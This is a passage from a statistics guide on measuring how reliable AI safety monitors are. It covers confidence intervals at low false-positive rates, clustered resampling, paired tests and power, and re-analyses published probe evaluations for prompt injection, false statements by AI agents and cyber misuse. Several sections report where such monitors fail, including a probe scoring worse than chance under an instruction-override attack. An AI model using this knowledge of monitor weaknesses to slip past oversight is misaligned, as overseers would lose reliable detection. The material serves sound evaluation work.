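The bootstrap also fails when the observed count is zero, even at a fixed threshold. If a monitor flags none of the harmless prompts, every resample contains only unflagged prompts, so the FPR is zero in each one and both limits of the interval are zero. Similarly, if a detector catches every positive, both limits for the true-positive rate are one. This affects all three versions of the bootstrap, although software may return an error for BCa.

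One of Karne's tables contains two such intervals. It gives results, averaged over three training runs, for versions of a safety classifier fine-tuned on different data. One version has an FPR of 0.0% on 2,000 indirectly worded harmless prompts, with a 95% interval of [0.0, 0.0]. Another has a miss rate of .000, with an interval of [.000, .000], on 88 harmful requests that the protected model had answered only when they were worded less bluntly.

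If the classifier flagged none of the 2,000 prompts, the exact two-sided interval for the FPR is 0% to 0.18%. With no misses in 88 requests, the interval for the miss rate is 0% to 4.1%. The miss rate could be about one in 25, and this uncertainty matters more than the uncertainty in the FPR. Averaging over three runs does not triple the sample, because each run uses the same requests. An evaluator who reports bootstrap intervals throughout a table should replace them with exact intervals wherever the count is zero or equal to the total.

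Intervals based on one or two events are also unreliable, because the same test could easily have produced none. André and colleagues give an example from medical imaging, a task in which 98% of the images belonged to one class and several models had an accuracy of 98%. On simulated test sets of 50 images, the percentile intervals for these models' accuracy had coverage between 57% and 69%. About 36% of such test sets contain no errors, since 0.98^50 = 0.36, and each of those gives a zero-width interval at 100%.

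### What coverage studies have found

André and colleagues tested interval methods on 19 models for each of 12 image segmentation tasks and 19 for each of 12 classification tasks. To know the true performance, they fitted a smooth distribution to each model's real results and treated it as the population. They generally drew 10,000 simulated test sets of each size, from 10 to 250 examples, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. For some metrics, they also simulated larger test sets.

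The percentile interval was the most reliable bootstrap interval across metrics. The basic interval was usually the worst, because it tended to be off-centre. BCa was often the best for averages in small samples, but its coverage for medians got worse as the sample grew, because leaving out one example at a time can produce at most three different medians. The TPR at a strict FPR has the same weakness, since most negatives can be removed without moving the threshold. For accuracy on 10 examples, coverage was about 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for percentile and 88% for BCa. The differences were small with more than 25 examples.

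These results support using the percentile interval as a default for accuracy or AUROC. They give weaker support for using it for the TPR at a low FPR, which was not tested and depends on far fewer examples.

Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005) tested bootstrap intervals for the TPR at fixed FPRs in *Pointwise ROC Confidence Bounds*. They simulated normally distributed scores for data sets of 25 to 10,000 examples, split about equally between the classes, and built 1,000 intervals with a stated confidence of 90% for each setting. With 10,000 examples, coverage was mostly close to 90% but poor near the ends of the ROC curve. On small data sets, the bootstrap intervals were far too narrow. Intervals based on kernel smoothing tended to be too wide there, and the paper recommended them for small data sets as the more cautious choice.

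They also tested bootstrap intervals that keep the threshold fixed. Coverage fell below 90% at high thresholds, where the FPR is low, and it fell further for detectors that separated the classes well. Their plots use a linear FPR axis from 0 to 1, so they do not show how any of the methods performs at an FPR of 0.1%.

The same simulations show why a second test often gives a TPR outside the first test's interval. A confidence interval is meant to contain the true rate, but a new measurement has its own sampling error. If the second test is the same size, the difference between the two measurements has twice the variance of either one. Macskassy and colleagues therefore widened the intervals by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Anyone replicating a published TPR should allow for this added variance before concluding that the detector has changed.

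### Confidence bands for a whole ROC curve

Evaluators often plot an ROC curve with a shaded region made by joining the intervals at each FPR. Even if each interval has 95% coverage at its own FPR, the region contains the whole curve less than 95% of the time, because the curve can leave it at any FPR. Macskassy and Provost compared ways of building bands that contain the entire curve, using a data set on forest cover types. They found that the joined intervals were too narrow, while bands from two methods used in medical statistics contained the whole curve about as often as their stated confidence level.

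The first is the fixed-width band, whose upper edge is the whole curve shifted up and to the left and whose lower edge is the curve shifted down and to the right. The direction of the shift depends on the numbers of positives and negatives, and a bootstrap determines the distance.

The second uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between an observed cumulative distribution and the true one. With 95% confidence, an observed rate is within 1.36/√n of the true rate at every threshold simultaneously. Combining these limits for the FPR and the TPR gives a rectangle around each point of the curve, and the outer corners of the rectangles form the band.

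A band is useful when the evaluator picks an operating point after looking at the curve. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band is just as wide at low FPRs as in the middle of the plot. With 1,000 negatives, it extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of each measured FPR, so a point with a measured FPR of 0.1% could have a true FPR of up to 4.4%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million negatives. At very low FPRs, the evaluator does better to choose one or two target FPRs in advance and calculate intervals for those.

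### Resampling conversations, prompts or sources

Like exact intervals, bootstrap intervals are too narrow if the evaluator treats related examples, such as turns from one conversation or rewordings of one prompt, as independent.

The correction for correlated turns in the rule-of-30 example was a case of the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a rate. For clusters of m examples each, it is

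design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same cluster. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes that detect malicious instructions inserted into what a computer-using AI agent sees. The test set for each type of attack had 20 recorded tasks, with about 200 clean steps and 20 steps containing an attack. They calculated intervals for the AUROC by resampling whole tasks, rather than individual steps, 1,000 times.

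The next table shows how clustering would affect the one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR if a probe flagged none of the 200 clean steps in such a test set. The bounds are based on the effective sample size, assuming ten clean steps per task.

| Correlation within a task (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of clean steps | Upper bound on FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.8% |
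| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 13.9% |

The relevant correlation is between flags, not scores. It can vary with the threshold and is hard to estimate from a handful of false positives. A simple check is to count how many clusters the false positives come from. If ten false positives come from three conversations, the threshold is about as uncertain as if there had been only three false positives.

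To bootstrap clustered data, the evaluator draws clusters with replacement and includes every example in each. This keeps positives and negatives from the same cluster together, so the resamples preserve any correlation between them. Karne resampled whole requests this way because each harmful request appeared in three wordings. The procedure accounts for dependence but does not fix the problem with the highest scores. With 20 tasks, the task containing the highest-scoring clean step is missing, along with all its other steps, from 36% of resamples.

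Li and colleagues note that their intervals account only for which tasks happened to be in the test set, not for variation from retraining the probe or splitting the data differently.

When there are several levels of clustering, the evaluator should usually resample the highest one, such as users instead of their conversations. This stops working when the highest level has only a few members. Suppose 1,000 negatives come from five public data sets of 200 each, and two examples from the same data set have a correlation of 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, so the effective sample size is about 200. Five data sets are too few to resample reliably, and the evaluator would do better to report the FPR on each one separately.

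## Testing whether one detector is better than another

Papers that compare detectors often give each TPR its own confidence interval and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. That check can miss a real difference. Suppose detector A catches 100 of 200 positives and detector B catches 122 of another 200, at thresholds fixed in advance. The Wilson intervals, 43% to 57% and 54% to 67%, overlap. Yet if the detectors were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 3% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, the *p-value*, is below 5%.

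Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two margins of error, whereas independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If both estimates have a standard error of e, the intervals separate only when the TPRs differ by more than 3.92e, but a difference of 2.77e is significant at the 5% level. Intervals of about 83% would stop overlapping at 2.77e. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* gave 84%.

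*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives two valid shortcuts for comparing detectors. The difference between two detectors is significant if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and it is not significant if one detector's interval contains the other's estimate. The second shortcut assumes independent estimates, so it can fail when both detectors run on the same examples.

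### McNemar's test for fixed thresholds

Testing both detectors on the same examples usually makes a comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two exam scores, 50% and 60%, where the gap means less if the candidates sat exams from different years, because one exam may have been easier. Similarly, a test set with unusually obvious positives raises both detectors' TPRs, and much of this error cancels in the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons whenever practical because they reduce the variance without requiring more test examples.

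For detectors with fixed thresholds, the evaluator can sort the positives into a table of four cells. Here is a made-up example with 100 positives:

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A misses | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The detectors agree on 80 positives, which do not help to rank them. Of the 20 on which they disagree, B catches 15 and A catches 5. If their true TPRs were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip. The exact version of *McNemar's test* computes the probability of a split at least this uneven. The chance of 5 or fewer heads in 20 flips is 21,700/2^20, or 2.1%. Doubling this to include splits at least as uneven in A's favour gives a p-value of 0.041.

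If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the results as 50 of 100 and 60 of another 100, the p-value would be 0.16. Pairing also narrows the confidence interval for the difference. With d for the share of positives on which the detectors disagree and Δ for the difference in TPR, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − Δ²)/n1).

In the example, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 percentage points with pairing, compared with 7.0 without it. Pairing therefore narrows the 95% interval for B's advantage from between −3.7 and 23.7 points to between 1.5 and 18.5.

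Like the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact test is cautious because counts are whole numbers. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often it finds a significant difference when the two rates are equal. At the 5% level, this error rate averaged 2.0% across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.041 to 0.027. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%, but it stayed below 5% in every scenario. It is the better default for comparing detectors, while the exact test suits a developer who needs to guarantee a maximum error rate.

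An evaluator comparing TPRs should include only positives in McNemar's table. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts for a language model that checks a web security scanner's alerts. The first prompt kept 48 of 87 real vulnerabilities (55.2%) and the second kept 54 (62.1%). The second kept 13 that the first missed, and missed 7 that the first kept. McNemar's exact test gave a p-value of 0.26, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the difference was not significant.

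However, those 20 disagreements appear to cover all 91 alerts, including 21 false ones. The number of correct decisions rose from 58 to 64, which matches 13 wins and 7 losses. Each prompt rejected 10 of the false alerts, but not necessarily the same 10. If all 20 disagreements were about real vulnerabilities, the p-value of 0.26 applies to the TPR. If 7 wins and 7 losses were about false alerts, the split on real vulnerabilities would be 6 to 0, with a p-value of 0.03. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a study of image classifiers, reports both McNemar's test on all images and a bootstrap on the recall of each class, and warns that they may disagree for this reason.

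The evaluator also needs to compare FPRs, because a looser threshold alone can raise a detector's TPR. *Compbdt*, which describes an R program for comparing medical tests, says the traditional method is to run a paired test, such as McNemar's, on each rate. At very low FPRs, the test on negatives has little power. Suppose A flags 2 of 1,000 negatives and B flags 6 others. The p-value is 0.29, so the data do not show that B has a higher FPR. But in the planning section's worked example, a single detector has a TPR of 55% at an FPR of 0.2% and 69% at 0.6%. A threefold difference in FPR, which the test on 1,000 negatives did not detect, could therefore account for a 14-point lead in TPR.

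### A paired bootstrap for thresholds set on the test data

To find out which detector has the higher TPR at the same FPR, the evaluator has to set both thresholds for that FPR. If the thresholds come from the test negatives, McNemar's test treats them as fixed and so leaves out their errors. A paired bootstrap includes them:

1. Draw positives and negatives separately, with replacement, and keep both detectors' scores for each example drawn.
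2. Set A's threshold for the target FPR using A's scores on the drawn negatives, and B's threshold using B's scores on the same negatives.
3. Record B's TPR minus A's.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences as a 95% interval.

A bootstrap interval for the difference in TPR that excludes zero is evidence that one detector is better at that FPR. Using the same resamples for both detectors, rather than bootstrapping each separately, preserves any correlation between their errors. If both give their highest scores to the same few negatives, a resample without those negatives lowers both thresholds, and the difference in TPR changes less than either TPR does. If the examples come in clusters, the evaluator should resample whole clusters.

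The rule for setting the threshold can also bias the comparison. At a target FPR of 0.1%, the "at most" rule gave a TPR of zero for the prompted model discussed earlier, which rates texts 0, 1 or 2, while a probe with finer scores could operate at the full 0.1%. It is fairer to compare the two at an FPR that the prompted model can reach, such as 0.15%.

The paired bootstrap also fails when only a few negatives lie above the threshold. A single unusual negative can then determine which detector looks better.

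### How many positives a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose the true TPRs are pA and pB, their mean is p̄, and their difference is Δ. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power and a separate sample of positives for each detector, each sample needs

n1 = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)))² / Δ².

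If both detectors run on the same positives and disagree on a share d of them, the number is

n1 = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − Δ²))² / Δ².

The table applies these formulas to fixed thresholds:

| True TPRs | Separate samples, positives per detector | Shared positives, 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 77 | 155 | 234 |
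| 50% and 70% | 93 | – | 37 | 57 |

Distinguishing a TPR of 50% from one of 60% thus requires 388 positives per detector, or 776 in total, if the detectors are tested on separate samples. If they are tested on the same positives and disagree on 20% of them, 155 are enough. The rate of disagreement cannot be lower than the difference in TPR, so one cell of the table is empty. If the detectors' hits were unrelated, they would disagree on 50% of positives, and the test would require 391 shared positives, about half the total for separate samples.

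The formula is about right for the mid-p test, but the exact test would need roughly 20 more positives where the table gives 155. With the 37 or 57 positives in the last row, the exact test's power would be slightly below 80%. The exact test cannot give a significant result with fewer than 6 disagreements, even if they all favor the same detector.

An evaluator can estimate the rate of disagreement from a pilot study. Sun and colleagues had 21 false alerts and calculated that it would take about 200 to detect a 10-point improvement in the share of false alerts removed. The paired formula gives the same figure for 25% disagreement.

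All these numbers rise when the thresholds come from a limited set of negatives. In the worked example, 200 positives and 10,000 negatives give a standard error of about 5 points for the TPR at a 0.1% FPR. If two equally good detectors each have a standard error of 5 points and their errors are independent, the difference between their TPRs has a standard error of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. They will differ by 10 points or more by chance about one time in six. An evaluator who counted only the error from the positives would put the standard error of the difference at 5.0 points and call most of those differences significant.

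More positives cannot make up for too few negatives. With 10,000 negatives in the worked example, the threshold alone contributes 3.7 points to each detector's standard error, or 5.3 points to the standard error of their difference if the threshold errors are independent. Even with unlimited positives, the chance of detecting a true 10-point difference would then be about 47%. If the threshold errors had a correlation of 0.5 because the detectors share negatives, the chance would be 76%. With 100,000 negatives and independent threshold errors, 80% power is possible, but it requires more positives. The number needed per detector rises from 388 to about 500 for separate samples, and from 155 to about 200 for shared samples.

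Obuchowski's *DESIGNROC*, a program for planning comparisons of diagnostic tests, can do this kind of calculation for the TPR at a fixed FPR or the area under the ROC curve, with paired or separate samples. The user has to supply the parameters of a curve based on normally distributed scores, so the result depends on how well that curve fits at very low FPRs.

### Randomness in training and in the model's answers

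Two probes with the same design and training data can perform differently because training starts from random weights. A number called the *seed* determines these weights. Variation between seeds matters when claiming that one design is better than another, but not when choosing which of two finished probes to deploy, because the operator will use those particular probes.

Kramár and colleagues trained 100 seeds of each probe architecture and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They measured error as a weighted average of false-positive and false-negative rates over several data sets, with the most weight on false positives from ordinary traffic. To compare two architectures, they resampled the seeds of each, picked the best seed of each on validation data, and counted how often one architecture's pick had a lower test error than the other's.

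Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages scores over short windows of text and takes the highest average. This probe beat both linear baselines in every resample. But it beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their performance, in only 51% of resamples. It beat a variant of itself that combines scores differently in 48%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that they would need more seeds or a larger evaluation set to find the best of the three.

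Every resample uses the same test set, so these percentages leave out the error from having a limited number of test examples. Wang makes this objection to any noise estimate based only on repeated training on the same questions. Suppose every seed of architecture A catches the same 100 of 200 positives, and every seed of B catches the same 104. B then wins 100% of resamples. But if the two disagree on 20 positives, B alone catches 12 of them and A alone catches 8. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.50 for that split, and A could easily come out ahead on a new test set.

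This omission hardly weakens the result against the linear baselines. The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. The other linear baseline had an FPR of 13.6% on harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Sampling error in the test set is very unlikely to explain gaps this large. The comparison among the top probes was already undecided, and sampling error makes it more uncertain.

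The confidence intervals that Kramár and colleagues plot for their probes also cover only uncertainty from the choice of seed. An ordinary bootstrap would not work, because the best of the 100 seeds appears in 63% of resamples and is selected every time it appears. They therefore fitted a smooth distribution to the validation and test errors and drew new sets of 100 artificial seeds from it. Their interval for a prompted Gemini model covers only uncertainty from the limited test set, because they ran the model once at temperature zero, a setting that minimizes randomness in its answers. The two kinds of interval appear in the same plot but measure different sources of uncertainty, so whether they overlap is little evidence of whether a probe is better than the prompted model.

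An evaluator can account for both sources of error by resampling seeds and test examples together. In each round, the evaluator draws new seeds for each architecture, picks each architecture's best seed on validation data, and compares the two selected models on the same fresh resample of the test examples.

Prompted models add another source of randomness if they can give different answers to the same text. Wang calls this prediction noise, and it can be larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracies near 50% would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to find the difference significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. For a prompted detector, the evaluator could run it several times on each positive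 and use the share of runs that flag it, although this doesn't increase the number of positives.

### Choosing the best of many

A researcher who tries many detectors on one test set and reports the best result will usually overstate that detector's performance. Suppose probes on 30 layers of a model all have a true TPR of 50% at a fixed threshold, and the test set has 100 positives. Each measured TPR has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured TPR will average about 60%, and there is a 58% chance that at least one probe reaches 60%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, which makes the overstatement smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between all pairs, the highest measured TPR would average about 55%.

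An ordinary confidence interval for the winner does not correct this, but testing the winner on separate data does. In the example, the winner's measured TPR on the separate data would again average 50%.

In the Gemini study, the median seed for one architecture had a test error of 0.076, the seed chosen on validation data had 0.045, and the best seed on the test data had 0.022. Choosing the seed on the test data instead of the validation data would have halved the reported error. Validation data are noisy too, and for another architecture the seed chosen on them had a slightly higher test error than the median seed (0.086 compared with 0.084).

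Kramár and colleagues used an automated search, AlphaEvolve, to generate and evaluate about 2,500 architectures. They believe much of the early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to score well on the metric. The resulting probes improved less on the test metrics than they had during the search. Training each candidate with several seeds reduced the noise.

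Sometimes the researcher wants to report many comparisons instead of only the winner. If 30 probes are no better than a baseline and the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one probe differs significantly from the baseline at the 5% level. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0017. If two detectors disagree on 20 positives, the split must be at least 18 to 2 to meet that threshold, whereas 15 to 5 is enough for a single exact test at the 5% level.

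In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) made 72 comparisons to test whether probes detect wrong tool calls by AI agents better than three simple measures of the model's uncertainty. The comparisons covered three models, four conditions (normal use and three kinds of attack) and two metrics, AUROC and average precision. If there were no real differences, about 3.6 of the 72 uncorrected tests would be significant at the 5% level on average.

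The study's main analysis used a permutation test. Each of 10,000 rounds swapped the scores of the probe and the uncertainty measure for a random selection of tasks, keeping all the steps of a task together, and recalculated the difference. After a Holm correction for each metric, six comparisons were significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under an attack that tries to override the system's instructions. The probe's AUROC there was 0.431, worse than chance, while the uncertainty measures scored between 0.730 and 0.758.

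They also computed *simultaneous intervals*, which should all contain their true values at once in 95% of repeated experiments. In each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds, they drew one set of tasks, used it for all 72 comparisons, and recorded the largest deviation from the original results, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for every interval. If the 72 comparisons were independent, the multiplier would be about 3.4, making the intervals over 70% wider. It can be smaller when results rise and fall together, and using the same tasks for every comparison accounts for this.

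Of the 72 simultaneous bootstrap intervals, 22 excluded zero. The permutation tests found only six differences, even though they corrected for just 36 comparisons at a time, so a stricter correction does not explain the gap. Bhandari and Lingthep attribute it to how the two methods estimate uncertainty. One possible reason is that a permutation test assumes the two sets of scores are interchangeable when neither detector is better, but a probe's probabilities and a measure of uncertainty may be on different scales. Converting both to ranks before swapping would make them more comparable. The bootstrap may also underestimate uncertainty with only 96 groups of tasks. The evidence is strongest for the six differences that the permutation tests found, and weaker for any that only the bootstrap found.

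Researchers lose less power to a correction if they decide in advance which comparisons matter. The cattle study applied the Holm correction to a main family of ten tests. It treated the rest as exploratory and used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for language model evaluations, supports paired and clustered comparisons with corrections for multiple tests. The power calculation should also account for the number of tests. A single comparison needs 155 shared positives to distinguish a TPR of 50% from 60% with 80% power, if thresholds are fixed and the detectors disagree on 20% of the positives. If it is one of 72 comparisons and has to meet the strictest Holm limit, it needs about 355.

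## Checking the recall figures in published interpretability evaluations

Few papers give a confidence interval for a TPR at a low FPR, but readers can often compute one from a few counts. These counts may be listed in an appendix or recoverable from the printed percentages.

### From printed percentages to counts

1. Find the number of positives (n1) and negatives (n0) behind the figure. Training-set sizes and totals over several test sets are not a substitute.
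2. Convert each percentage into a count, and check that the count is a whole number within rounding.
3. Multiply the target FPR by n0 and round down. The result, k, is the number of false positives that the threshold could allow.
4. Compute the exact interval for the TPR from the positives. Use k and n0 to find the range of the threshold's true FPR, with the beta distribution from the section on setting thresholds.
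5. Decide whether the paper's claim holds anywhere in those ranges. It takes less data to show that a signal exists than to rank two detectors or to say how many cases a deployed monitor would catch.

For the second step, a TPR of 56.8% on 37 positives must be 21 detections, because 20 would give 54.1% and 22 would give 59.5%. If the paper does not state the number of examples, the reader can look for a denominator that fits a whole column of percentages, as 26 did for LaRA. This stops working when the gaps between possible rates are smaller than the rounding. For example, any percentage with two decimal places fits a data set of more than 10,000 examples.

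The table applies the first three steps to four evaluations mentioned earlier. The last two columns assume that the evaluator sets the threshold on the negatives listed.

| Evaluation | Positives | Negatives | False positives allowed at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, one concept | 36 | About 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with extra negatives | 36 | About 3,640 | 36 | 3 |
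| False statements by AI agents | 37 runs | 295 runs | 2 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse, short everyday prompts | 431 | 33,132 | 331 | 33 |
| Cyber misuse, multi-turn conversations | 259 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Spam and dishonesty | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |

### Averaging over 500 concepts

AxBench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether a method can distinguish texts that contain a concept (positives) from texts that do not (negatives). It covers 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". A language model wrote the positives by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Most negatives are ordinary answers from the model under study. A few are *hard negatives*, which are chosen to resemble positives. In AxBench, these use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

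Wu and colleagues state that each concept has about 72 test examples. Their data set statistics list roughly 38,000 test examples in total, or 76 per concept. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) reuse ten of the concepts in *Retrieval is Enough* and explain the difference. Each concept has 36 positives and 36 random negatives, plus two to eight hard negatives.

With about 40 negatives, the smallest nonzero FPR that can be measured is 2.5%, so a threshold for a 0.1% FPR would have to be set at the highest negative score. The true FPR at that threshold would average 2.4%, with a 95% range of 0.06% to 8.8%, and there is a 96% chance that it would exceed 0.1%. The TPR is also uncertain because there are only 36 positives. If the detector caught 18 of them at that threshold, the exact 95% interval for the TPR would be 33% to 67%.

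Averaging over 500 concepts reduces only the random error. Suppose every concept has the detector from the section on setting thresholds, with normally distributed scores and a true TPR of 13.8% at a 0.1% FPR. If the evaluator sets each threshold at the highest score among 40 negatives, the measured TPR averages 44.5%. With 500 independent concepts, the standard error of that average is below one percentage point, but the average is still more than three times the true TPR because each threshold tends to be too low.

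In their appendix, Wu and colleagues plot ROC curves averaged over all concepts. The left edge of these curves does not show the TPR at a 0.1% FPR, even if the curves look smooth.

They never report such a figure, though. Their main metric is AUROC, which a small sample estimates without bias, so averaging over many concepts reduces the error without leaving a bias behind. For an AUROC of 0.94 with 36 positives and 40 negatives, the standard error for one concept is about 0.03. With 500 independent concepts, the standard error of the average falls to 0.0013. The design-effect formula from the section on the bootstrap gives 0.0033 if the errors for any two concepts have a correlation of 0.01, and 0.0096 if the correlation is 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, adding more concepts would hardly reduce the standard error further.

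Some correlation is likely because the concepts share negatives. The training set has 36,216 examples, which is consistent with 72 positives for each of 500 concepts plus 216 negatives shared by all of them. A difference-of-means reading vector therefore subtracts much the same average for every concept. The test negatives overlap too. The 18,000 random test negatives are generated from only 3,000 test instructions, so each instruction is used for six concepts on average. If the answer to one instruction scores high on many concepts, it lowers many AUROCs at once.

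How much correlated errors matter depends on the size of the gap between methods. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups a model's activations into clusters and uses the best-matching cluster to detect each concept. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, its mean AUROC is 0.937, compared with 0.911 for features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into a large set of components) and 0.946 for both a linear probe and a difference of means. If all errors were independent, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.002, and both gaps would be clear. If the errors for different concepts had a correlation of 0.1 and nothing cancelled between methods, the standard error would be 0.014. The 0.026 lead over the sparse autoencoder would then be borderline, and the 0.009 deficit against the other two methods could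 be noise. Since all the methods run on the same texts, much of the shared error probably cancels, and the lead over the sparse autoencoder is fairly safe.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also report an AUROC against hard negatives alone, where their method scores 0.856 and a language model trained to answer questions about activations scores 0.756. Only 48 of the 768 test examples are hard negatives, spread across ten concepts, and the rest are positives or random negatives. By a standard approximation, each average AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The gap of 0.10 is about 2.6 standard errors if the methods' errors are independent, which is decent evidence for these ten concepts but weaker for others. A TPR at a strict FPR would be meaningless here because, with two to eight hard negatives per concept, the lowest FPR above zero is between 12.5% and 50%.

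The data for a useful low-FPR figure may already exist. Wu and colleagues also test every method with 3,600 extra negatives, which makes about 1% of the examples positive, because most real text does not contain a given concept. With 3,640 negatives, a target of 0.1% allows three false positives, and the threshold's true FPR has a 95% range of 0.03% to 0.24%. In the example with normally distributed scores, the average TPR over many concepts would be about 14%, almost exactly the true value. The TPR for any single concept would still be imprecise, since there are only 36 positives.

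That calculation assumes 3,600 unrelated negatives. If the extra negatives come from the same pool of instructions in the same proportions (70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics), they contain at most 2,080 different instructions, because the pool has only 1,000 text instructions and many would have to be repeated.

On this larger set they report the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed positives).

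Unlike AUROC, F1 on a set with few positives is sensitive to false positives at low FPRs. A detector that catches 18 of 36 positives has an F1 of 0.62 with 4 false positives (an FPR of about 0.1%) and 0.40 with 36 (about 1%). On the smaller set, each of these FPRs would produce less than one false positive on average, so F1 would hardly differ. Wu and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes F1, apparently on the examples they then score, so their F1 values are probably somewhat too high for every method. They conclude that the ranking of methods changes little between the two sets, and this bias is unlikely to overturn that conclusion.

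### A steep curve that depends on a few false alarms

The results table in *AgentDecept* lists 37 positive and 295 negative runs for the false-statement probe, whose steep ROC curve served as an example earlier. Every printed TPR corresponds to a whole number of detections. A second detector, which also looks for concealment and evasive wording, has 39 positive runs.

| Nominal FPR | False-statement probe | 95% interval | Combined detector |
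|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 8% to 35% | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 39% to 73% | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91% to 100% | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

These are exact intervals for fixed thresholds. The first two do not overlap, so the probe would very probably catch far more positives at the looser threshold on a new test set too. The true FPRs of the two thresholds are less clear.

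The FPR is per conversation turn, but the results table does not give the number of neutral turns. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of the 295 harmless runs, or 44, would contain at least one.

The AUROC rules this out if it compares whole runs, as the listed counts suggest. Pairing every positive run with every negative run gives 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs. An AUROC that rounds to 0.979 means the negative run scored higher in at most 234 of them. At the 1% threshold, the probe missed 30 positives, and any negative run above the threshold must have outscored all 30. Eight such runs would account for 240 pairs, so there can be at most seven. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 16 positives, so by the same argument at most 14 negative runs scored above it.

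The probe therefore flagged at most 2.4% of harmless runs at the stricter threshold, which is much better than the turn-level figure might suggest. But if the neutral turns come from these runs, the false alarms that set the threshold come from seven runs or fewer. A threshold set using seven independent false positives can easily have a true FPR of half or twice the measured one. If both thresholds had half their nominal FPRs, the TPR at a true 1% FPR would be 56.8% instead of 18.9%. If they had twice their nominal FPRs, it would be below 18.9%. The neutral turns might also come from other runs, in which case the FPR on these 295 runs is separate from the FPR used to set the threshold.

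The main conclusions still hold. *AgentDecept* concludes that the activations contain a detectable signal, and that a high AUROC does not ensure a high TPR at a strict threshold. With a standard error of about 0.017, the AUROC is far above chance. Even the seven detections at the strict threshold are good evidence of a signal. The exact interval for 7 flagged runs in 295 has an upper limit of 4.8%, and a detector that flagged runs at random at that rate would catch seven or more of 37 positives only 0.2% of the time.

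The individual TPRs don't support much more than that. Another probe with a TPR of 35% at a nominal 1% FPR might be no better, and an operator could not use the table to predict how many false statements a deployed probe would catch. The runs also may not be independent, because the benchmark's 477 tasks are variations on 257 original ones.

### Zero false positives in 61 conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on several kinds of harmless input. Two of the sets consist of hard negatives, which are legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble requests for help with an attack. One set has single prompts, and the other has multi-turn conversations.

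The false-positive rates in the paper's main table, which lists 16 classifiers, suggest that the test set has 61 multi-turn hard negatives. The column for these conversations has 13 distinct values, all multiples of 1/61, including 1.64%, 3.28%, 4.92% and 6.56% (1/61 to 4/61). A set of 122 conversations could also produce these rates, but only if all 13 false-positive counts were even. The miss rates for multi-turn attacks are multiples of 1/259, and 61 + 259 = 320, the number of multi-turn test examples listed in the appendix.

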